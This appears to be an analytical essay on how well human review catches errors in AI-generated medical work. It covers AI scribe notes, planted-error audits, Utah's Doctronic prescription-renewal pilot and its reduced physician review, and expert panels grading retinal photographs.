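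Comparing notes with recordings would reveal more, but the recordings may not exist. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long a supplier keeps audio and transcripts. According to Fairweather, NHS England's information governance guidance lets organisations delete recordings once the clinician has signed the summary, unless they keep them to monitor safety and accuracy. A clinic that wants to delete most recordings could choose which notes to audit just after sign-off and keep only the recordings of those consultations. Clinicians would then not know, when signing a note, whether the team would check it.

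Published research does little to fill the gap. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered 52 studies of AI scribes from 2023 to 2026. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, reports that few of these studies formally audited accuracy and that almost none of those in real clinics graded errors by harm.

### How many errors clinicians notice in drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

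One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth answered a message about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general advice about stomach viruses. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Yet 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. Physicians should have been able to catch most of these errors from medical knowledge and a careful reading of the message, so the lack of a recording doesn't explain the misses well.

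The study was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from 43 to 82 percent. Physicians may also take more care with real patients, whom they know and could harm. But errors may have been easier to catch than in real work, because more than a fifth of the drafts had one. Biro and colleagues suspect that physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If they are right, clinicians may miss a larger share of errors as models improve, which would cancel part of the benefit of better drafts. The study does not show how many physicians would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies, because all of them worked from drafts.

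A 2026 trial in a paediatric emergency department examined errors that arose naturally during real care. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a discharge document assembled from standard templates or one drafted by a language model, and they analysed 117 cases. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 model drafts before signing. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports what happened to two kinds of error:

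| Kind of error | In the drafts | Corrected before signing | Share corrected | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% | 61–93% |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 | 27% | 13–48% |

The gap is still wide, although the intervals are calculated as if the errors were independent, which they may not be if the model expanded the same abbreviation wrongly in several documents. An invented statement stands out to a clinician who knows what happened, but a wrong expansion appears where the clinician expects an entry. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either looks normal in a list of past illnesses.

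The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records. Only 58 of those records began as model drafts, however, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could be as high as about 5 percent. The 16 wrong expansions that clinicians left in were evidently minor. The trial therefore shows that clinicians overlook some kinds of error much more than others, but it provides little evidence of how often they overlook dangerous ones.

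An experiment with mammograms gives clearer evidence that a machine's suggestion can change experts' judgments. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The corresponding figures for inexperienced radiologists were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

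The radiologists had the image in front of them, so giving reviewers the source does not prevent over-reliance. Reading a scan differs from checking a note, and a real product with wrong suggestions in 30 percent of cases would soon lose its users' trust. Still, an auditor who reads the note before playing the recording may hear what the note led them to expect. Auditors would reduce that risk by listing the main facts from the recording before opening the note.

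Editing can also make a draft less complete. In the South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, physicians mostly removed an invented splint, but raters scored the edited notes slightly lower for completeness than the untouched drafts. The scores were 4.23 and 4.34 out of 5, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The edited notes still scored higher than handwritten notes on every measure reported. Physicians may have lowered completeness partly through sensible trimming, since a shorter note is often easier to use.

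Careful review also takes up time that the scribe was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool to compare AI-drafted replies with real ones, and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. A hospital that expects a scribe to save several minutes per visit therefore gives its clinicians a reason to skim its drafts.

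### What sign-off leaves for a later audit

Suppose an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes and 50 of them contain an error. Clinicians who catch 60 percent of the errors correct 30 notes and sign the other 20 with the errors still in them. A quality team audits a random 5 percent of the signed notes. Its sample of 50 will include, on average, one of the 20 notes with errors, and the other 19 will stay in patients' records uncorrected.

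The table repeats the calculation with the catch rates from the two studies of drafts. The last column uses the approximation from the earlier section on sampling.

| Errors caught at sign-off | Notes corrected | Bad notes signed | Bad notes in the audit, on average | Chance that the audit includes none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82% (unsupported statements) | 41 | 9 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 60% (assumed) | 30 | 20 | 1.0 | 36% |
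| 33% (patient messages) | 17 | 33 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 27% (wrong expansions) | 14 | 36 | 1.8 | 16% |

Even at the lowest catch rate, clinicians who review every note correct 14 bad ones. A perfect check of five percent of notes, with no sign-off, would correct two or three. Poor sensitivity therefore doesn't justify replacing full review with a small sample, but it is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof that a note is correct.

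The audit adds few corrections and is too small to show how well sign-off works. If the team finds one bad note in 50, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, with an upper bound of about 9 percent. If clinicians had signed every draft without reading it, the rate would be 5 percent, which is below that bound, so the audit can't rule out that their review had no effect.

A team learns more by comparing the recording, the original draft and the signed note for each sampled visit. It can then count the errors in the draft and see how many the clinician corrected. But if 50 in every 1,000 drafts are bad, the team would have to examine about 2,000 visits to find the 100 or so bad drafts it needs for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

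### Planting known errors in the review queue

Planted errors provide those 100 cases much faster. Someone checks one fact in a draft against the recording, for example that the doctor prescribed 5 mg of amlodipine. Software then changes it to 10 mg, records the change and puts the draft in the clinician's normal queue. To plant an omission, the software could delete a patient's remark about weight loss. If the clinician signs without correcting the error, the software restores the correct text before the note reaches the record or the pharmacy.

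The share of planted errors that clinicians correct estimates their sensitivity. If they correct 60 of 100, the interval is 50 to 69 percent. If they correct 12 of 20, it widens to 39 to 78 percent. Twenty physicians who each receive two planted errors a month would together receive 100 in about ten weeks. Each physician would have received only about five by then, far too few to judge their individual sensitivity.

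The clinic can also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain:

errors remaining ≈ real errors corrected × (1 − sensitivity) / sensitivity

In the example, clinicians corrected 30 real errors. If their review has a sensitivity of 60 percent, about 30 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 20 errors remain. Uncertainty in the sensitivity alone puts the number remaining between about 13 and 30, which is much more informative than an audit that finds one bad note in 50. Someone does have to separate the edits that corrected real errors from those that only changed the style.

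The paediatric trial shows how far off this estimate can be when planted errors are easier to notice than real ones. Clinicians in the trial corrected 24 of the 44 errors of the two kinds and left 20. If the hospital had measured sensitivity only with planted unsupported statements, it would have found about 82 percent and concluded that only five errors remained. A clinic should therefore copy its planted errors from real ones it has found in the same tool's output.

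Planting too many errors would also distort the result, because clinicians who come across one every morning will read more carefully than usual. That may be good for patients, but the measured sensitivity would apply only while the planting continued. Clinicians should know that the clinic plants errors, though not when. The clinic also has to make sure the software restores the original text every time, since a failure would leave a false dose in a real patient's record. Using notes about fictitious patients avoids this danger, but it cannot measure how much remembering the visit helps clinicians catch errors.

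### Why the share of text edited is a weak substitute

Measuring how much clinicians change each draft takes no expert time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, which commonly measured message length and edit distance (how much the sent text differs from the draft).

The amount of text changed is a poor measure of how serious an error was. The invented note in the first section has 31 words. Correcting the amlodipine dose changes one word, or 3 percent, while deleting the harmless sentence about alcohol removes four, or 13 percent. A dashboard that tracked edits would count the alcohol deletion as four times the size of the dose correction, even though the dose correction is the one that protects the patient.

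An edit also does not show that the clinician found the error. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, between 35 and 45 percent of physicians sent each flawed draft unchanged, but at least 65 percent missed each error. So for each of the four drafts, at least a fifth of the physicians changed something and still left the error in. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83 percent of the drafts but left most of the wrong expansions in place. Yesil recommends software that compares the original drafts with the final records to find errors that persist. But that comparison shows only what clinicians changed, and someone still needs the recording or the chart to see what they should have changed.

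A clinic can plant errors in drafts to test whether a falling edit rate reflects better drafts or less careful reading. If clinicians still catch the same share of planted errors, the drafts have probably improved. The edit rate is more useful for deciding whose notes to review. A physician who signs hundreds of long notes without changing a word may not be reading them, and the clinic could include more of that physician's notes in a focused review.

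### Responsibility and the clinician's memory

Defenders of sign-off can reply that, besides catching errors, it makes one person responsible for answering questions about the note from the patient or another doctor and for correcting it. A quality team that reads a sample a month later cannot take on that responsibility for notes it didn't read. Being responsible also gives clinicians a reason to read carefully, but the simulation's results cannot show how strong that incentive is because the physicians had no real patients to harm.

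NHS organisations keep some responsibility for a note after a clinician signs it. NHS England warns in its guidance that they may still be liable for claims that arise from AI products, and it describes the law in this area as largely untested. A hospital that knows its clinicians miss certain errors, and could measure how many, would find it hard to argue that the signature was a sufficient safeguard.

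The better argument for sign-off is that the clinician remembers things about the visit that the recording does not capture. This memory probably helps most with catching invented statements, such as a follow-up appointment nobody arranged, and less with remarks the clinician has forgotten by the time of signing. Signing each note before the next patient comes in would help, where the schedule allows it. An auditor sometimes needs the clinician's memory too. If a note describes a normal abdomen and nobody mentions it on the recording, only the clinician or the patient can say whether the examination took place.

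## Utah's prescription pilot and its step from full review to five to ten percent

NHS England expects clinicians to keep approving every note, however well the scribe performs. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, physician review decreases in steps. Doctors first approve each prescription renewal before it goes out, then check renewals after they go out, and finally check only 5 to 10 percent of them each month.

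The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 and described it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The contract began in October 2025, and Doctronic renewed its first prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, the state does not enforce certain licensing rules against the company while the pilot runs.

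The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. After checking the prescription, the chatbot asks whether the medicine works, what side effects it causes, what else the patient takes, and whether the patient's health has changed or blood tests are due. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 medicines excludes controlled substances but includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

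### The three phases

Schedule B of the agreement, which is Doctronic's own proposal, sets out how much physicians review:

| Phase | What physicians review | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Every renewal decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Afterwards |

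In the first two phases, physicians judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the chatbot took an accurate history, and how well it screened for drug interactions. Phase three adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system. In every phase, an automated judge reviews every conversation, and pharmacists can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician.

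The signed text counts patients across all drugs together, but press accounts describe the phases differently. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI handles that class on its own. HLTH (2026) describes 250 reviewed refills, then a period in which doctors sample 10 percent of cases, then random audits.

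The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews before renewals went out, instead of about 250. The director of the state's AI office can amend Schedule B in writing, so the parties may have agreed to the stricter count after signing.

The agreement names benchmarks, such as the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but it sets no numerical pass mark for any phase. As written, a phase ends when enough patients have gone through it, even if physicians disagreed with one renewal in five. The office can still demand further safeguards or end the agreement at any time. Some of the benchmarks are also poor guides to safety. For example, the approval rate would look better if the system started approving requests it should have refused.

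The state's general rules for such pilots go a little further. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies' public reports should give the date of each phase change and the benchmark results that triggered it. They should also compare the AI's disagreements with human reviewers against a measured rate of disagreement between humans. Outsiders could use these reports to judge a decision to reduce review, but only after the company and the state had made it.

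### What a clean result in each phase would show

If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.2 percent by the rule of three. With 1,000 renewals, it would be 0.3 percent. The table shows how likely physicians are to find no serious errors at different true error rates. The last two columns assume 257 requests a month, the average for January to September 2026. Physicians would review about 13 of these at five percent and 26 at ten percent.

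| True rate of serious errors | No errors in 250 | No errors in 1,000 | No errors in a month's 26 | No errors in a month's 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 78% | 37% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 0.7% | 88% | 94% |
| 1% | 8% | under 0.1% | 77% | 88% |
| 2% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 59% | 77% |

Phase two provides the strongest evidence about the error rate. But the patient may already be taking the drug when a physician finds an error, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review. Phase one protects its patients better, but a system with a 0.5 percent error rate would have more than a one-in-four chance of passing with no errors found.

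In phase three, a fault present in 1 percent of cases has a 12 to 23 percent chance of appearing in a month's sample. A full year would yield about 150 to 310 reviewed cases, roughly as much evidence as phase one produces. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in those nine months, or at most 67 a month. If the sample includes only those renewals, physicians would read three to seven a month and have at most a 7 percent chance of seeing the 1 percent fault.

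The bounds for the first two phases are also somewhat optimistic. Under Schedule B, physicians review every decision, but only 72 percent of the AI's decisions in the first five months were renewals. The rest were escalations, which can't send a patient the wrong drug. If 250 decisions included 180 renewals and reviewers found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for renewals would be 1.7 percent. Some patients also come back for a second or third prescription. Several renewals for one patient give reviewers less evidence than the same number for different patients, because the AI may repeat the same mistake for that patient.

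As in a small clinic, a fixed percentage gives the weakest protection while the pilot is small, which is when the state knows least about the system. Full review also takes the least time at that stage. At five minutes each, reviewing all 257 requests would take about 21 hours a month. A minimum number of reviews, such as 300 a month or every renewal if there are fewer, would avoid the problem. The percentage would then apply once the service had grown enough for it to require more reviews than the minimum.

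### One high-risk drug

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, points out that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. He also says that many patients' health has changed when he sees them after six months (Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Suppose apixaban accounts for 2 percent of requests, about four times its share if all 190 drugs were equally common. Physicians would see about five apixaban cases among the first 250 patients and 20 among the next 1,000. If all 25 were free of serious errors, the true error rate for apixaban could still be as high as 11 percent. In phase three, an apixaban case would appear in the sample once every two to four months, so collecting the 59 clean cases needed to rule out an error rate of 5 percent would take nine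 to 19 years.

If physicians instead reviewed every apixaban request, they would read about five cases a month and reach 59 in a year. Spending the same money on a slightly larger random sample would add almost no information about apixaban. The drug is therefore a natural candidate for its own stratum, in which physicians keep reviewing every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

Some faults would affect every renewal of a drug. If the chatbot never asked apixaban patients about bleeding, a physician could notice the omission in the first conversation, so the small number of cases would hardly matter. But even full review may miss a problem if the missing fact is a blood test that neither the AI nor the reviewer has access to. Researchers raised this objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), they noted that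 public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and warned, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

### Five months of results

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It added that Doctronic had graded its own disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The lack of incidents shows little about how the AI would perform alone, because a practitioner had to authorise every prescription and could stop a wrong renewal before it harmed anyone.

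In May the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* give the percentages but not the number of cases. The percentages are equivalent to these figures for every 1,000 cases:

| AI's decision | Cases | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
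| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 thought the escalation overly cautious |

The first physician agreed with the AI in about 848 of 1,000 cases, or 85 percent. If "wanted more information" counts as a vote against renewal and "overly cautious" as a vote for it, kappa is about 0.61, which is well above chance but far from perfect agreement. The physicians also knew what the AI had recommended, which could have swayed them towards agreeing, as happened with the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The test would be fairer if physicians read the chatbot's conversation before seeing its decision.

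The two kinds of disagreement carry different risks. An inappropriate renewal can harm a patient, while an unnecessary escalation delays the refill, and some patients who can't get a refill quickly stop taking their medicine. The physician Leana Wen, quoted in Deseret News (2026), points out that stopping is dangerous in diseases such as hypertension and diabetes. The state called the overcaution appropriate for a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

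### From 91 to 97 percent

Doctronic's publicly quoted figure of 97 percent agreement with human doctors is the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed renewals that the first did not approve. As far as the published accounts show, nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician approved.

With that design, a second review can raise the agreement figure but never lower it. If the first physician approves a share *a* of the renewals, and the second approves a share *b* of the rest, then

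reported agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

With *a* at 0.91 and a result of 0.97, *b* is about two-thirds. Of the 65 renewals that the first physician queried in the table, the second approved about 43, and neither approved the other 22. A useless system would also score well under this formula. If two doctors decided by tossing coins, the first would approve half of the renewals and the second would approve half of the rest, giving 75 percent agreement. A third doctor doing the same would raise it to 87.5 percent.

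Suppose a second physician had also read the 655 approved renewals and objected to 5 percent of them, or 33. Both physicians would then have approved 622 of the 720, or 86 percent. The result would be 97 percent if a renewal needed one approval and 86 percent if it needed two. Statisticians know this problem from studies of diagnostic tests, where it is called discrepant analysis.

The state attributes the gap to doctors disagreeing with each other, and Fierce Healthcare likewise describes it as expected disagreement between reviewers. That is plausible. If one cautious physician always asks for a recent blood test, it would be unfair to count every such request as an AI error. But the second opinions don't measure how often doctors disagree in general, since they cover only cases that one doctor had already questioned. A second doctor's approval also doesn't show that the blood test was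 unnecessary. Someone would have to obtain the result and see whether it changed the decision.

Doctronic could remove most of the bias with little extra work. The second physician would read all 65 queried renewals and a random tenth of the 655 approved ones, without knowing which were which. Three objections among the roughly 66 sampled approvals would represent about 30 among all 655. A third physician could then decide every case on which the first two disagreed, whichever of them had objected.

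### Thirteen renewals without a denominator

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the Utah radio station KUER published them in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the figures, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The state was only then starting to review the company's results, using ten volunteer clinicians. Of the renewals that physicians had reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI on all 13.

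Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is at most 26 percent, far below the 72 percent of cases in which the AI had recommended renewal by May. The two figures probably have different denominators. A request may end before the AI makes a decision, for example if the patient gives up, asks for a drug not on the list, or fails the identity check. "Completed" could also exclude renewals that a physician stopped. Without a count at each stage, nobody outside the pilot can tell how many requests the AI assessed.

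The share of renewals flagged is also uncertain, because Nonalgorithmic reports 13 flagged renewals but not how many were reviewed. It is also unclear whether the volunteers or Doctronic's own physicians flagged them. If the reviewers read 600 renewals, the share would be 2.2 percent, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.7 percent. If they read only 100, it would be 13 percent. Even if physicians had reviewed all 2,317 requests, the share would be 0.6 percent, twice the upper bound that a clean phase two would give.

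The severity of the 13 safety concerns is also not public. One might be a missing kidney test, or a drug that the patient should have stopped taking months ago. Still, these cases are the best available guide to what phase three would miss. If the AI produced 13 such renewals every nine months and physicians read a random five percent of all renewals, they would see one about every 14 months. At ten percent, they would see one about every seven months. The others would go to patients unless a pharmacist, a patient or the automated judge intervened.

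The company also reports no adverse events. If the AI issued 600 renewals and none of them harmed anyone, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 0.5 percent. That calculation assumes Doctronic would have learned of any harm. But a patient who bleeds six weeks after a renewal goes to a hospital, which may not know about the pilot, so a fair count would require following up with patients.

Outside review is better than a company grading itself. Ten volunteers could do the work in about ten hours each if two of them spent five minutes each on every one of 600 renewals. It is less reassuring that the state published the company's agreement rates in May, months before outsiders had checked them. Stevens (2026) reported at the start of October, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that the state was bringing in outside evaluators as it added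 new pilots, which include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, and asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, when a clinician may adjust the dose or notice a side effect or a new interaction.

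The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing and approving every AI renewal before it went to a pharmacy. It promised to involve the board more closely, and the two have since formed a joint working group. The reply is a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger. But the board also objected to what would happen once that review ended, and a safeguard used only in phase one is not evidence that phase three is safe.

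In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up the objection about missing records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should continue only if the system had access to each patient's existing health record, and weighed the advantages of access against the information that US prescribers normally have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is reasonable, because doctors often renew without seeing the patient, but it makes the missing baseline more important. Even with a 2 percent rate of serious errors, the AI could be an improvement if ordinary renewals are often careless, but it would be worse than current practice if they are rarely wrong. It would help if the volunteers also reviewed some renewals by Utah physicians, mixed in with the AI's and with the author hidden.

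Researchers outside Utah disagree more about the conditions for AI prescribing than about the idea itself. Michelle Mello of Stanford considers most of the listed medicines low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, but warns of "scope creep", in which permission for one narrow use soon leads to much wider use. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes another group of academics who see a possible benefit for people with chronic disease, if easier renewals help them keep taking their medicines. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he told the Associated Press that the systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical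 students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Responsibility is also disputed. In England, a named clinician is responsible for each note they approve. The Utah agreement allows a Doctronic physician to be the named prescriber while relying on the AI and never contacting the patient, and the state will not discipline the physician for doing so. Patients can still sue, but Mello finds the contract unclear about how far Doctronic would be accountable for an injury. Once review falls to 5 or 10 percent of renewals, the named prescriber may never have read the other 90 percent or more.

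### When the state could reduce review

Published accounts confirm only that the pilot reached phase one. In July the Associated Press reported, in a story run by ABC News, that doctors were still reviewing all orders, and Fierce Healthcare described the pilot as in its first phase seven months after it began. Nonalgorithmic's article of 19 November describes the planned phases but not the current one, so it is uncertain whether the pilot had left phase one by December 2026. The original twelve-month term ended in late October. The agreement permits one extension of up to twelve months, which the state has probably granted, since the service was apparently still running in November.

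At 257 requests a month, the pilot could have reached 250 patients in about a month, so the length of phase one needs explaining. Perhaps the parties count patients by class of medicine, as press accounts suggest. Few requests may have reached a decision, or the state may have chosen to wait. Any of these would make the pilot more cautious than a quick reading of Schedule B implies, but only the state's promised reports on phase changes could show which is true.

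The state could base the change on evidence about errors instead of a count of patients. If it allowed serious errors in at most 0.5 percent of renewals, ruling out a higher rate would take 598 reviews with no serious errors, about as many renewals as the AI completed in nine months. A perfect record would therefore only just justify ending full review for the list as a whole. If even a few of the 13 flagged renewals were serious errors, the pilot would need a much longer record, or the state would have to defend a higher limit.

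The pilot would also need a rule for returning to full review, because under the agreement no finding automatically restores it. Suppose an update raised the rate of serious errors to 5 percent. A monthly sample of 13 would have only a 49 percent chance of including a bad case, so the first one would take two months on average to appear in the sample. Meanwhile, the service would produce about 13 bad cases a month. Full review of the first few hundred renewals after each update would reveal the change within weeks, and physicians could stop the errors before they reached a pharmacy.

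Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has already described one such change. He told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, in response to the escalations that physicians found overly cautious. Those made up about 9 percent of all cases. If the AI began to renew them, more than one in ten of its renewals would be of a kind it had never approved while physicians were checking every decision. The reviewers thought those patients' prescriptions could safely have been renewed, but with a looser threshold the AI will also approve renewals for similar patients, including some it was previously right to escalate. The record from before the change contains little evidence about these patients, so the count of clean reviews should start again for them.

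## How expert panels reduce individual error: the grading of retinal photographs

In Utah's pilot, second opinions could only raise the reported agreement with the AI. Eye researchers have tested fairer ways to combine experts' judgments on diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes and can lead to loss of sight. Graders examine photographs of the back of the eye for signs such as bleeding and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), then rate the retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative.

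### The same photographs graded alone, by vote and after discussion

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues needed reliable grades to test an AI grader (*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, 2017). Three retina specialists each graded 1,813 photographs alone, then discussed each disagreement until all three agreed. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately. The table compares all these grades with the specialists' final consensus. An eye counts as diseased if it had moderate retinopathy or worse.

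| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three retina specialists, each alone | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Three ophthalmologists, each alone | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

By the final consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate retinopathy or worse. The specialists' majority vote had found 185 of them, and discussion added the other 25, of which the majority had graded 22 as free of retinopathy. Across the whole scale, discussion raised the majority's grade for 97 photographs and lowered it for 16, so the vote had erred mainly by missing disease.

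A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms explained 36 percent of the differences, and image artefacts, such as dust spots that look like disease, explained another 20 percent. Discussion corrects such errors easily, because once one grader points to a spot, the others can look again. Other disagreements arose because the specialists used different boundaries between two grades, and they had to agree on more precise definitions to resolve these.

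These results probably overstate the specialists' accuracy, because Krause and colleagues measured them against a standard they had made themselves. The specialists also discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed. If all three had overlooked the same haemorrhage, the photograph would have been recorded as normal in the standard, and their error would not have been counted.

A panel's consensus is more useful if another panel would reach the same one. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, gave 499 photographs to five panels of three retina specialists. One panel settled its disagreements in person. The other four worked remotely, with each specialist reviewing the disputed photographs in turn. The remote panels' final grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's (weighted kappa 0.92 to 0.96), although this form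 of kappa gives little weight to one-step differences in grade.

In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) repeated whole grading procedures on 129 eyes. Their readers had more than ten years' experience and used a finer, 12-step scale. Single readers, majority votes and pairs of readers with a senior adjudicator all gave reproducible grades, with weighted kappas above 0.8. Majority voting had the highest kappa but left 11 percent of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5 percent for the other two methods, so Domalpally and colleagues preferred two readers and an adjudicator. A panel adds less with readers this experienced than it would in a new programme.

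### How much a majority vote can gain

Suppose each reviewer judges a note correctly with probability *p*, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

accuracy of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If each reviewer is right on 80 percent of notes and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 90 percent of notes with three reviewers and 94 percent with five. The limit is lower if every reviewer misjudges the same 10 percent of notes, for example because an invented examination fits the visit perfectly. Each reviewer can still be right on 80 percent of all notes by being right on 89 percent of the others, but a panel of any size can be right on at most 90 percent of all notes.

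| Reviewers | Independent errors | 10 percent of notes mislead everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |

A third reviewer helps whether or not reviewers tend to make the same errors, but if they do, a sixth and seventh add almost nothing. A clinic would gain more from giving its reviewers the recording, or from adding a pharmacist, who is likely to overlook different things.

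A small panel's results hardly show whether its members' errors are independent or whether they all miss the same cases. The ophthalmologists in the retinal study each found about 75.5 percent of the diseased eyes. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have found 84.9 percent, close to the actual 83.8. But if all three had missed the same tenth of the diseased eyes, and each had independently found 84 percent of the rest, their majority would have found 83.8 percent. The two predictions differ by about two photographs out of 210. A much larger panel would show a clearer difference, since its majority would find nearly all the diseased eyes if errors were independent, but at most 90 percent if every member missed the same tenth.

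### Errors that only one reviewer notices

Majority voting can do harm when most reviewers miss an error. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians who edited replies to patients missed two-thirds of the errors. If three such physicians reviewed a reply independently, at least two of them would notice a given error only 26 percent of the time, less often than one physician working alone. If an error counted whenever any of the three noticed it, the panel would find 70 percent of errors.

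| One reviewer notices | At least two of three notice | At least one of three notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 26% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

Accepting any reviewer's flag produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2 percent of good notes, three reviewers will flag about 6 percent. When a note has a recording, someone can check each flag in a few minutes, so a clinic looking for wrong doses and omissions should usually accept any flag and then verify it. Voting makes more sense for questions of judgment that a recording can't settle, such as how much harm an omission could have done.

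Chest X-rays show that the best rule depends on the kind of finding. In a study for Google, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 images. They measured how well the panels agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, with the following results for four of the six findings:

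| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Any reader's finding counts | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

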